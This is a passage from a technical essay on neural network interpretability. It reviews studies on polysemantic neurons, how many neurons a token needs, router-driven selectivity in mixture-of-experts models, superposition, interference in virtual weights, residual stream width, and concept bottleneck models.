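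This is better evidence than a list of texts, but it can miss modes that rarely occur. The paper's own example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A small sample of text might contain no tornadoes at all, and the neuron would then look perfectly clean. (The two words also share the ending "ado", so it is debatable whether these are two concepts or one spelling pattern.)

*NeuronScope* (2026) assumes that many neurons fire on several distinct patterns. It uses AI agents to split a neuron's firings into separate components, describe each one, and revise the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. In three open models, these descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in one pass.

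The better match is only weak evidence of how mixed the neurons are. A description with several parts will usually predict a neuron at least as well as a description with one, and the agents could also correct their mistakes. The findings of *NeuronScope* and Tigges and colleagues are compatible. Both allow a neuron to have several patterns, and they differ mainly on how many neurons do and how much the minor patterns matter.

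### What neurons add to the stream

Each neuron writes only one vector, so Shone and Dunlap asked what that vector contributes to the model's output. They tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A neuron whose output vector combined "cat" and "car" would add both to the residual stream whenever it fired, and one of them would be noise for later layers. A low rate of such neurons suggests that training avoids them. Neurons could still be mixed on the input side, like the "John" neuron, or have one meaning when their activation is positive and another when it is negative.

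The 1% is a share of cases, so mixed neurons that rarely fire barely affect it. If the rate were also 1% in a large model that uses 286,000 neurons on each token, about 2,900 of them would be adding two unrelated concepts.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes neurons much easier to read, because their outputs don't need a new translation for every layer.

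The *Neuron Persona Library* is a cruder test of output vectors. For each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, the model was asked "Who are you?" twice, once with the neuron's output vector added to the stream and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be something other than an AI. With one neuron from layer 7, it said it was a smallpox virus. The added or subtracted vectors were up to 1.25 times as long as the typical stream vector, so the replies show what a direction can make the model say under extreme conditions but are poor evidence of what the neuron does when it fires normally.

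A more practical test of readability is whether neurons help someone inspect a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons based on their descriptions, their contributions to the output and the texts that excite them. Without further training, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Used as steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

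These results are encouraging, and they would be hard to get if neurons were arbitrary mixtures. But a search through several hundred thousand neurons could find a good one for a chosen topic even if most of them were unreadable.

### Circuits made of neurons

On the subject-verb agreement task, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were as small as equally faithful circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B were enough for the task. If features were spread thinly over many neurons, the neuron circuits should have needed many more parts than the autoencoder ones.

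Part of the gap in earlier comparisons came from how researchers estimated each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in one sentence ("The parent") to its value in another ("The parents") and averages how sensitive the model's preference is to it along the way. Neuron circuits found with this method were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, so that one pass through the simplified network gives every neuron's contribution. They used RelP only to choose the neurons, and the remaining gap closed when they tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

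If anything, the comparison favored the autoencoders. An autoencoder never reproduces a layer exactly, and Arora and colleagues let the remaining error count as part of the circuit. This error can carry a lot of information that nobody can interpret, and a circuit of neurons has no such error.

Circuits of equal size could mean that neurons are good units or that the autoencoders' features are bad ones. Autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features, which makes their circuits larger. Circuit size also doesn't measure whether the parts are readable. Each of the 200 neurons might have several other functions in other sentences without affecting the result.

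The task is also easy. It consists of four sets of simple template sentences, with 300 pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. But Arora and colleagues got similar results on two Gemma 2 models, and they tried a harder task in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. In that task, they found small groups of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

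### How many neurons a token needs

A circuit for one grammatical choice covers only a small part of what the model does. Tigges and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs to keep all its predictions nearly intact. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

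If the loss is 2 nats per token, a plausible value for a language model, this increase is 0.058 nats. The model then assigns a probability of about 47% to a correct next token that would otherwise have received 50%. This average can hide larger damage on a few important tokens, but most of the weak activations clearly don't matter much.

Tigges and colleagues exempted the 512 neurons of each layer's shared expert, which runs on every token, from the test. inneratom-ai points out that the model keeps 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18%, when the shared expert is included. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs only 12% of them for the same rise in loss.

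inneratom-ai's count for 23 models, which uses the same 2.9% limit, covers 17 dense models (without experts) and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The pattern in Gemma 3, a smaller share of neurons but a larger number in larger models, holds in every dense family:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons per token | Rise in neurons | Rise in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
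| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 100× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 23× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 4× |

The number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters. In Gemma 3, a model ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as many neurons per token, but the total is still far more than anyone could read.

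Arora and colleagues' figure of 200 neurons differs from the other two studies' results mostly because choosing between "have" and "has" is only a small part of predicting a token. The studies also treated the remaining neurons differently. Arora and colleagues froze them at their average activations, which preserves any constant contribution, while the other two studies set them to zero. A neuron that always adds roughly the same vector therefore counts as necessary only in the studies that set neurons to zero.

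The 2.9% limit is also stricter for larger models. They have a lower loss to begin with, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute error. This may explain some of the growth in the number of neurons.

### What grows along with the width

The largest and smallest Gemma 3 models differ in depth as well as in both widths:

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 62 | 3.4 |
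| Residual width | 640 | 5,376 | 8.4 |
| Hidden width | 2,048 | 21,504 | 10.5 |
| Average neurons needed per layer | 776 | 4,623 | 6.0 |
| Needed per residual dimension | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.7 |

The larger model's greater depth accounts for a factor of 3.4 in the twentyfold rise. Within a layer, the number of neurons that a token needs grows sixfold, less than either width does, so by this measure each layer of the larger model is less crowded relative to its residual stream. The same seems to hold for two mixture-of-experts Granite models, where inneratom-ai attributes the increase mostly to the larger model's extra layers.

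The falling share doesn't necessarily mean that large models have neurons to spare. A layer could use a fifth of its neurons on each token and still need all of them across a corpus, because different tokens need different neurons. We would expect specialised neurons to be idle most of the time. Spare neurons would be unnecessary on every token, and the study doesn't count those.

Larger models in a family have also learned more, so they can extract more information from the same text. Using that information may take more neurons, even if each neuron is as easy to interpret as those in a smaller model.

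### Selective neurons or a selective router

Neurons in the experts look unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. This selectivity could be a property of the neurons, or it could come from the router, because an expert's neurons only run on the tokens the router sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron would respond strongly to chemical formulas, Korean text and the names of rivers. If the router sends only chemistry text to its expert, the neuron will appear to detect only chemical formulas.

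inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by replacing the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, a standard algorithm that clusters similar items without knowing anything about the experts. If the selectivity came from something special about the neurons and the tokens they were trained to receive, it should have largely disappeared. In fact the neurons looked almost as selective on the k-means groups. Much of their cleanness in these two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

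inneratom-ai has not run the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. There, the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not carry over.

Selectivity that comes from the router is still useful to someone who wants to understand a model as it runs. If the router never sends tokens about rivers to the neuron, the neuron's response to them has no effect. But then a description of the neuron is only valid together with a description of the router, and an unusual input that takes a different route could produce responses that nobody has seen. Because the selectivity comes from the router, clean expert neurons also aren't evidence about the neurons of dense models, which have to process every token.

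### Which texts the tests use

A neuron's apparent meaning depends on the texts that researchers use to study it, an objection that testingthewaters (2026) raises to the two Goodfire papers in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. People want interpretability partly to foresee problems, and ordinary text may not contain the situations in which those problems would occur.

The post lists kinds of text on which the neurons might be harder to read, including jailbreaks, random strings of words, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasise in training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation of what the model is doing should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

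Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer. Using only the descriptions, they could write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions do extend beyond the data. But this only tests whether a neuron fires on text that matches its description. An inspector looking for rare failures needs to know where else it fires, and one can't find that out by writing better examples of the expected concept.

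Testing neurons on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists would take little effort, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

If the 2026 audits are roughly right, a model can have mostly clean neurons and still store more features than it has dimensions, provided it compresses those features elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer uses superposition to compress features in its residual stream but not in its MLPs. The claim applies to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since compression has no benefit in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

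If Linsefors is right, adding neurons to the MLPs would not relieve the crowding.

Linsefors first argues that if features share neurons as well as stream dimensions, the MLP adds a second error to the interference it picks up from the stream, and later layers have to compute with both. The noise estimated earlier for 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions was 0.16. If each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 blocks computed new features from those of the previous block and added an independent error of this size, the total noise at the end would be about 0.9, almost as large as the signal.

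Real computations probably don't chain through every block, so the problem may be smaller than this. Even if sharing neurons adds noise, it doesn't follow that the neurons are monosemantic. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, monosemantic neurons became rarer as the input became more crowded. Models also tolerate some noise. For example, the small model in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* keeps connections that only make its predictions worse.

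Linsefors thinks networks are unlikely to learn to share neurons while reading from a noisy stream. Neither of the toy networks that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons is a counterexample. The one that Bhagat and colleagues examined was mostly correcting the noise. The later one does seem to share neurons, but it had no such noise to correct.

I find an argument about where compression is needed more convincing. Across all its layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 112 neurons for each dimension of its residual stream, so their output vectors would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. A single layer has only 3.5 neurons for each dimension.

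But this only shows that the stream needs compression more than the MLPs do. Nobody knows how many useful features an MLP layer has to compute, and if there were 50,000, a layer of 14,336 neurons would still be too small.

On a typical token, Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000 neurons, which write to 5,376 dimensions. If each neuron wrote a separate feature at equal strength in a random direction, the noise in the final stream would be about seven times as large as any one signal, and later layers could hardly read the features individually. Presumably many of these neurons write similar things, and a few write much more strongly than the rest. The number of neurons a token needs is therefore a poor estimate of the number of concepts involved, and a layer may hold fewer features than its neuron count suggests.

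Error correction could make sharing workable, but Linsefors thinks it is probably not worth it. This is plausible for Hänni and colleagues' construction, which uses half of its layers for rounding. It is less clear for Adler and Shavit's, where a threshold removes the noise as part of the same computation. An ordinary neuron already removes a little noise without extra layers, because a small input below its threshold has almost no effect on its output. Tigges and colleagues' finding that most weak activations are dispensable is consistent with either view.

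Linsefors's only direct evidence from a decomposed model comes from VPD, a Goodfire method for interpreting a language model's weights, which finds fewer "alive" subcomponents in the model's MLPs than there are neurons. If VPD finds everything the MLPs compute, they don't need superposition. But a decomposition that aims for few components could merge some and miss others that rarely matter. The evidence also sits uneasily with Linsefors's condition that the network should be near full capacity. A model with fewer components than neurons may have neurons to spare, in which case it isn't evidence of how a network near full capacity would behave.

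Even a small number of components would not guarantee readable neurons, because a network with more neurons than it needs can still spread each function over all of them, as Newgas's widest networks did.

Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons, an objection to Linsefors that Linsefors also discusses. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest how Linsefors could still be right. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A model could then recall a book's author by combining neurons for the period, the country and the genre, each of which it also uses for thousands of other facts.

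Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition of a feature. If only the period, the country and the genre are features, each has its own neuron and nothing is compressed. If the fact itself is a feature, because a large enough network would give it its own neuron, then the layer holds its features in superposition. The neurons are equally readable under either definition, but labelling each neuron is not enough to find a particular fact, which requires working out which combination of neurons recalls it.

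## The residual stream as a shared narrow channel

To find out which neurons work together to recall a fact, researchers have to trace the connections between them. Every connection between neurons in different blocks runs through the residual stream.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 458,752 neurons writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction. Each of the 1,024 attention heads can write along 128 more, which brings the total to 589,824 write directions. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so there are 144 write directions per dimension. Token embeddings, from a vocabulary of about 128,000, also enter the stream before the first block.

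*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) studied sixteen language models and found that the updates from different layers are correlated, so the figure of 144 overstates the number of separate signals. It is unclear by how much, because the paper's similarity measure ignores rotations, and two layers can count as similar while writing along different directions.

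### Virtual weights

Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights in their 2021 paper on transformer circuits. If an earlier component writes along a direction w and a later one reads along a direction r, the virtual weight between them is the dot product r·w. With a virtual weight of 0.5, raising the first component's activation by 1 directly raises the second one's input by 0.5. (Most models also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so the exact effect varies from token to token.)

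Llama 3.1 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different blocks. The later neuron in each pair is gated and reads along two directions, so the model has about 204 billion virtual weights between neurons, compared with 8 billion parameters.

Many of these connections are accidental. Suppose a two-dimensional stream serves three early neurons, which detect French text, chemistry and court cases. They write along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A later neuron should respond only to French:

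| Read direction of the later neuron | Virtual weight from French | From chemistry | From court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | −0.75 | 0 |

Reading along the French direction creates an unwanted connection of 0.6 from court cases. Someone who found this connection might conclude that the model had learned something about French case law. Tilting the read direction removes the connection but creates an unwanted one from chemistry. No read direction that still detects French avoids both, because the court-case direction is 0.6 times the French direction plus 0.8 times the chemistry direction.

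The same thing happens in larger streams. The virtual weights from n writers to n readers through m dimensions form a table of rank at most m. If every reader were connected only to its own writer, the table would have rank n. So when n is larger than m, some unintended connections can't be zero.

In a wide stream, each accidental connection is small, but there are many of them. A neuron in the last block of Llama 3.1 8B can receive input from 444,416 neurons in earlier blocks. If all the directions were random and had length one, a typical virtual weight would be about 0.016, and about 600 would exceed 0.05 by chance, which would make a genuine connection of 0.05 hard to find.

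### Telling real connections from accidental ones

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the accidental connections interference weights. It starts from the ReLU model of *Toy Models of Superposition* and treats it as a simple circuit that should copy each feature only to its own output. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the model has 10,000 virtual weights, of which only 100 are intended. If every feature direction had length one, the typical size of the other 9,900 weights would be at least 0.2.

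Ignoring small weights does not reliably remove interference, because interference weights and real ones can overlap in size. They do in a second toy model, where 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and the intended connections form a sparse random pattern. Olah and colleagues report the same overlap in a real language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

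Training the copying model again from a different random start gives a better clue. The intended weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. Running this test on a large model would take a lot of compute and would first require matching the features of the two models. The note is informal, and its authors ask readers to treat everything in it with low confidence.

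Interference can be defined in at least two ways. The first defines it as the difference between a virtual weight and the value that weight would have in an ideal network with room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

The best method for finding interference weights may depend on how they are defined. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) closely reproduced the second toy model and ranked its virtual weights with several methods. One method best identified the weights in the intended pattern, while the paper's own method best kept the loss low when only the top-ranked weights remained. Some of the filtered networks had a lower loss than the intact one, so the interference weights in this toy model measurably increase the loss.

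### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a one-block transformer they trained on English text and code. The model has a residual width of 256, four attention heads of dimension 64, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out the usual rescaling of the stream so that the virtual weights are exact.

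They replaced the neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads an MLP's input and predicts its output. They kept the transcoder's error as a separate term, so the rewritten model makes the same predictions as the original. Multiplying out its connections gives six families of virtual weights, whose sizes follow from the dimensions of the model:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
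|---|---|
| Token or position → output | 21 million |
| Token or position → MLP feature | 21 million |
| MLP feature → output | 17 million |
| Token or position → output, through attention | 84 million |
| Token or position → MLP feature, through attention | 84 million |
| Which tokens and positions attend to which | 105 million |

The original model has only 2.9 million parameters, but it has 16.8 million direct connections from its 4,096 input tokens to its 4,096 output tokens. Two matrices with a combined 2.1 million entries determine all of these connections, so training can't set each one independently.

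One result is that the token "IN" has its largest direct virtual weight to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", which ends in the token "IN", the next token should be "E". The direct, attention and MLP paths to the output each rank a different wrong token first, but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so the model still ranks it first overall.

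### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a virtual weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

½ · w² · average of s² · p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability the model gives to that token. Suppose a weight of 2 comes from a source with an activation of 1. Its effectiveness is 0.002 if the token has a probability of 0.1%, and 0.18 if the probability is 10%. A large weight towards an implausible token therefore has little effect.

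A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative if removal lowers the loss on average. Helpfulness is a more direct measure than effectiveness, but estimating it requires much more text because the same weight can lower the loss on one token and raise it on another. Turner and colleagues calculated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over 537 million tokens, but measured helpfulness over a billion tokens for a random sample of only 7,765 weights.

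Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moves "utions" far down the list, with a score about a thousandth of the best. "E" rises to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Sorting connections by effectiveness instead of size is sometimes unnecessary or only partly successful. For a feature that represents Chinese text, sorting by size already puts sensible connections at the top, including those to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. A feature for the ends of French words has its largest connections to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moves those down but leaves other harmful connections mixed in with the helpful ones.

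### How many are interference, and what happens without them

In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful, though many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The harmful weights also had much weaker effects. In magnitude, the positive helpfulness scores in the sample total about 13 times the negative ones, and the most helpful weight in each family scored at least ten times as much as any harmful one.

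There is no natural boundary between real weights and interference, because effectiveness varies continuously. A more practical question is how many weights one can remove. Turner and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least effective. The intact model's loss was 3.38 nats:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
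| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

This worked far better than removing the smallest weights first. Most of the connections in this model are therefore nearly irrelevant, and one can find many of them without measuring helpfulness. But 50 million weights is still far too many to read for a one-block model. Removing 99% left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, but it badly damaged the predictions.

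A smaller set of weights might be enough if one could choose them by helpfulness. In the sample, 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, which would be about 8 million weights if the same share holds across the whole model. This estimate is optimistic because the effects of removing many weights at once don't add up. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight would also take a lot of computation, even in a model this small.

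### Why knowing every feature isn't enough

Finding better features doesn't solve this problem. The clearest example, from "IN" to "utions", connects an input token to an output token, so the meaning of both is already known. Even if Linsefors is right that MLP neurons don't hold features in superposition, their outputs still share the residual stream.

A virtual weight also doesn't show whether the two features it connects are ever active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights whose features never activated together across millions of tokens. This can be discovered only by running the model on data, but a major reason to read weights is to learn what a model would do on inputs nobody has tried.

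Ignoring interference is therefore reasonable when studying what the model has learned, but less so when studying how it might fail. A connection that is idle on ordinary text could matter on an unusual input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers can exploit this kind of interference. Olah and colleagues think that interference weights probably matter less for alignment than real ones, but they are not fully convinced.

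Large weights can also mislead when they aren't interference. One feature in the tiny model fires on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from token positions, but they nearly cancel with the positional inputs that arrive through attention. Together they act as a roughly constant offset, so the feature depends little on position despite the large weights. The feature relies on attention to recognise code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from firing on them.

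Turner and colleagues suspect that the remaining weights would be sparser in a different set of units. If the model treats all French word endings alike, for example, one connection for the whole group could replace thousands of connections for individual tokens. This would make the model easier to interpret without changing any of its widths.

### Why loss might fall as one over the width

If crowding in the stream causes errors, a model with a wider stream should make better predictions. In 2025, Liu and colleagues used a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model to work out how quickly the loss should fall as width increases. They used weight decay to control how much the network superposes its features.

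When superposition is weak, the network stores only the most frequent features, without interference, and the loss comes from the features it leaves out. How quickly the loss falls with width depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, the total frequency of the features beyond the first m falls roughly as 1/√m, so quadrupling the width halves the loss.

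When superposition is strong, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. With many more features than dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the width, as the Welch bound suggests. The loss is a squared error proportional to this average, so quadrupling the width cuts it to about a quarter. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, provided the feature directions spread over all the available dimensions and the set of features stays the same as the width grows.

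Liu and colleagues then tested four families of open language models, treating tokens as the features and each token's vector in the output layer as its direction. The models appeared to be in the strong regime, and the part of their loss that depends on width fell roughly as one over the residual width.

The match is suggestive, but larger models in a family also have more blocks and more neurons, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stream's width. The result also depends on treating tokens as features. A model's vocabulary doesn't grow much with its width, so a wider stream necessarily has more room per token. The number of concepts a model represents, however, might well grow with width. In the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of stored features, so the features were as crowded as before.

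Even where the rule holds, quadrupling the width only halves the typical accidental virtual weight, so connections become cleaner more slowly than the loss falls.

### Effective dimensionality

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that width "buys ambient room, not effective dimensionality". The main measure is the participation ratio,

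PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along the i-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the participation ratio is 10. If one direction has nearly all of it, the ratio is close to 1.

For each prompt, Guda took the stream at the last token and removed the direction of the token the model was about to predict. The rest was split into a few leading directions, along which the prompts differ most, a second small group, and a remainder with thousands of dimensions. In the table, the remainder's values come from 224 prompts (14 short-answer questions, each in 16 wordings), and those for the leading directions come from 96 story openings:

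| Model | Residual width | PR of the remainder | PR of the leading directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | 3,584 | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 27B | 4,608 | 33.0 | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 5,120 | 45.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 8,192 | 42.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 48.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 64.7 | 17.4 |

Within a family, the wider model doesn't have a clearly higher effective dimensionality. The largest increase in the remainder is between the two GPT-OSS models, whose streams are equally wide. Guda also cites a 2023 study by Cheng and colleagues, who used a different method and found that the intrinsic dimension of OPT models stayed around 10 as their residual width grew from 1,024 to 4,096.

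These numbers depend heavily on the prompts. A set of 224 points can't vary along more than 223 directions, so the measurement could never have found thousands. Guda fairly replies that the measure is far below this limit, since it ranges from about 4 to 65 depending on the prompts and the part of the stream. But 14 questions in different wordings draw on very little of what a model knows, and a wide model might use its extra dimensions mainly for the rest.

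### Do the two results conflict?

The participation ratio can be far lower than the number of dimensions the features use, because it depends on how much the activations vary along each direction, and rare features contribute very little variance. Suppose a stream holds 10 common features with a variance of 1 each, and 4,000 rare ones that are active on one token in 10,000, with a variance of about 0.0001 each. If every feature has its own perpendicular direction, the features use 4,010 dimensions, but the participation ratio is only 10.8. With 8,000 rare features in a stream twice as wide, the ratio rises only to 11.7.

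Guda's experiments show that variance is a poor guide to importance. When Guda replaced the remainder with its value from one token earlier, the output of all ten models changed on every tested prompt, no later than the second generated token.

There would be a real conflict if the features were confined to a few dozen dimensions. Their directions would then overlap as much as in a stream of that size, and adding dimensions would not help. Something like this happened in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, where vision transformers trained with stronger weight decay used fewer effective dimensions and showed the predicted effects of interference, even though their layers had plenty of nominal width. However, those models only had to sort small images into ten categories. The fit that Liu and colleagues found is some evidence that language models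 do use the added dimensions, though it would be stronger if the models had differed only in width.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that their overlap reinforces the correct reading instead of adding noise. For example, a feature for French text could add a little to the reading of a feature for Paris, because the two often appear together. Such correlations would lower the effective dimensionality, and they would also mean that some of the small virtual weights between different features serve a purpose.

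### Would a wider stream be easier to read?

Nobody seems to have trained language models that differ only in residual width and compared how interpretable they are. In the closest experiment, Jermyn and colleagues found that toy networks with wider bottlenecks had more neurons that responded to most features. But those results don't show what happens to connections between blocks.

In theory, widening the residual stream could make a single genuine connection much easier to pick out. In the random-direction estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, about 600 accidental connections to a neuron in the last block exceed 0.05. Doubling the residual width to 8,192 would reduce this to about three, or about five if the number of neurons also doubled. In the latter case, the total noise from all active features might stay the same.

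This assumes that genuine connections keep their strength. With less noise in the stream, training could also use weaker connections that were not useful before, and these would again be hard to distinguish from accidental ones.

Turner and colleagues' model is small enough to test this. One could keep its block, heads, neurons and vocabulary fixed, train it with residual widths from 128 to 1,024, and measure what share of the virtual weights one can remove for the same rise in loss. It would also help to compare models with the same loss, since widening the stream adds parameters to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, unless one uses a method that avoids this.

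At a width of 4,096, the model's stream would have one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, so training could in principle set every direct connection between tokens independently. There would then be no reason for "IN" to point to "utions". Each connection would probably be more trustworthy, but there would still be 16.8 million of them to read, and more of them might reflect something real about which tokens follow which.

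## Narrow layers that are designed in

A wider residual stream would give features more room, but some designers instead add a layer that is narrower than those around it, either so that people can read it or so that the model needs less memory. How readable such a layer is depends less on its width than on whether anything ties its individual dimensions to particular meanings.

### Answering from named concepts

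In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions alone. One network graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays. Its bottleneck had ten dimensions, one for each property that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

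Almost any network can be converted in this way. One resizes a layer to have one neuron per concept and adds a term to the training loss:

L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here g computes the concept values from the input x, and f computes the answer from the concept values. The first term is the error in the answer, whose true value is y. The second adds up the errors in the concepts, whose true values are cⱼ, and λ sets their weight. One can also train the two parts separately, with f learning from the true concept values.

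The main advantage is that a person can correct the network. Suppose f computes severity as 0.5 × joint narrowing + 0.8 × bone spurs, and the network gives an x-ray a 1 for narrowing and a 2 for spurs. The severity is then 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that what looked like a spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that value to 0, and the severity drops to 0.5. In an ordinary network, a person could look for a "bone spur" direction and remove it, but the answer might still depend on the spur in some other way.

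When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the radiologists' own assessments, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Without corrections, the networks performed as follows:

| | X-rays: typical error in grades | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow layer | 0.443 | 17.3% |
| Narrow layer without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
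| Concept bottleneck, trained jointly | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The narrow layer by itself hardly affects performance. Tying it to concepts lowers accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points and slightly improves performance on x-rays. Both tasks suit the method unusually well, because radiologists use the same ten properties to assign the grade, and the researchers had cleaned up the bird data so that all members of a species had the same attributes.

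### Leakage

A concept value of 0.4 can carry more information than a yes or no. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show this with a task that has two concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least one is present. Suppose a network learns these values for concept 1:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Correct answer | Network's value for concept 1 |
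|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 |

Once rounded, these values predict concept 1 perfectly. But the exact value also reveals the answer, which is called leakage, so the rest of the network can ignore concept 2. If a person then rounds the 0.4 in the second row to 0, the answer may change to "no", even though concept 2 is present.

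Parisini and colleagues measure it by comparing how much the network's value and the true concept reveal about the answer:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If each concept in the example is independently present half the time, the true value of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty. The network's value for concept 1 removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A similar score measures how much concepts reveal about each other.

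Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on images of 3D shapes, and both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one network's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Their training differed only in λ, which was ten times smaller for the network whose accuracy fell.

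*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether a network's answers depend on what its concepts mean, without estimating information. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the images, and retrains the network. If the meanings matter, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten categories. Accuracy stays far above chance in an earlier design that feeds continuous concept values into its last layer.

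A low leakage score isn't always a good sign, though. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with almost no measured leakage predicts the answer directly from the image, so its concepts may contribute little to it.

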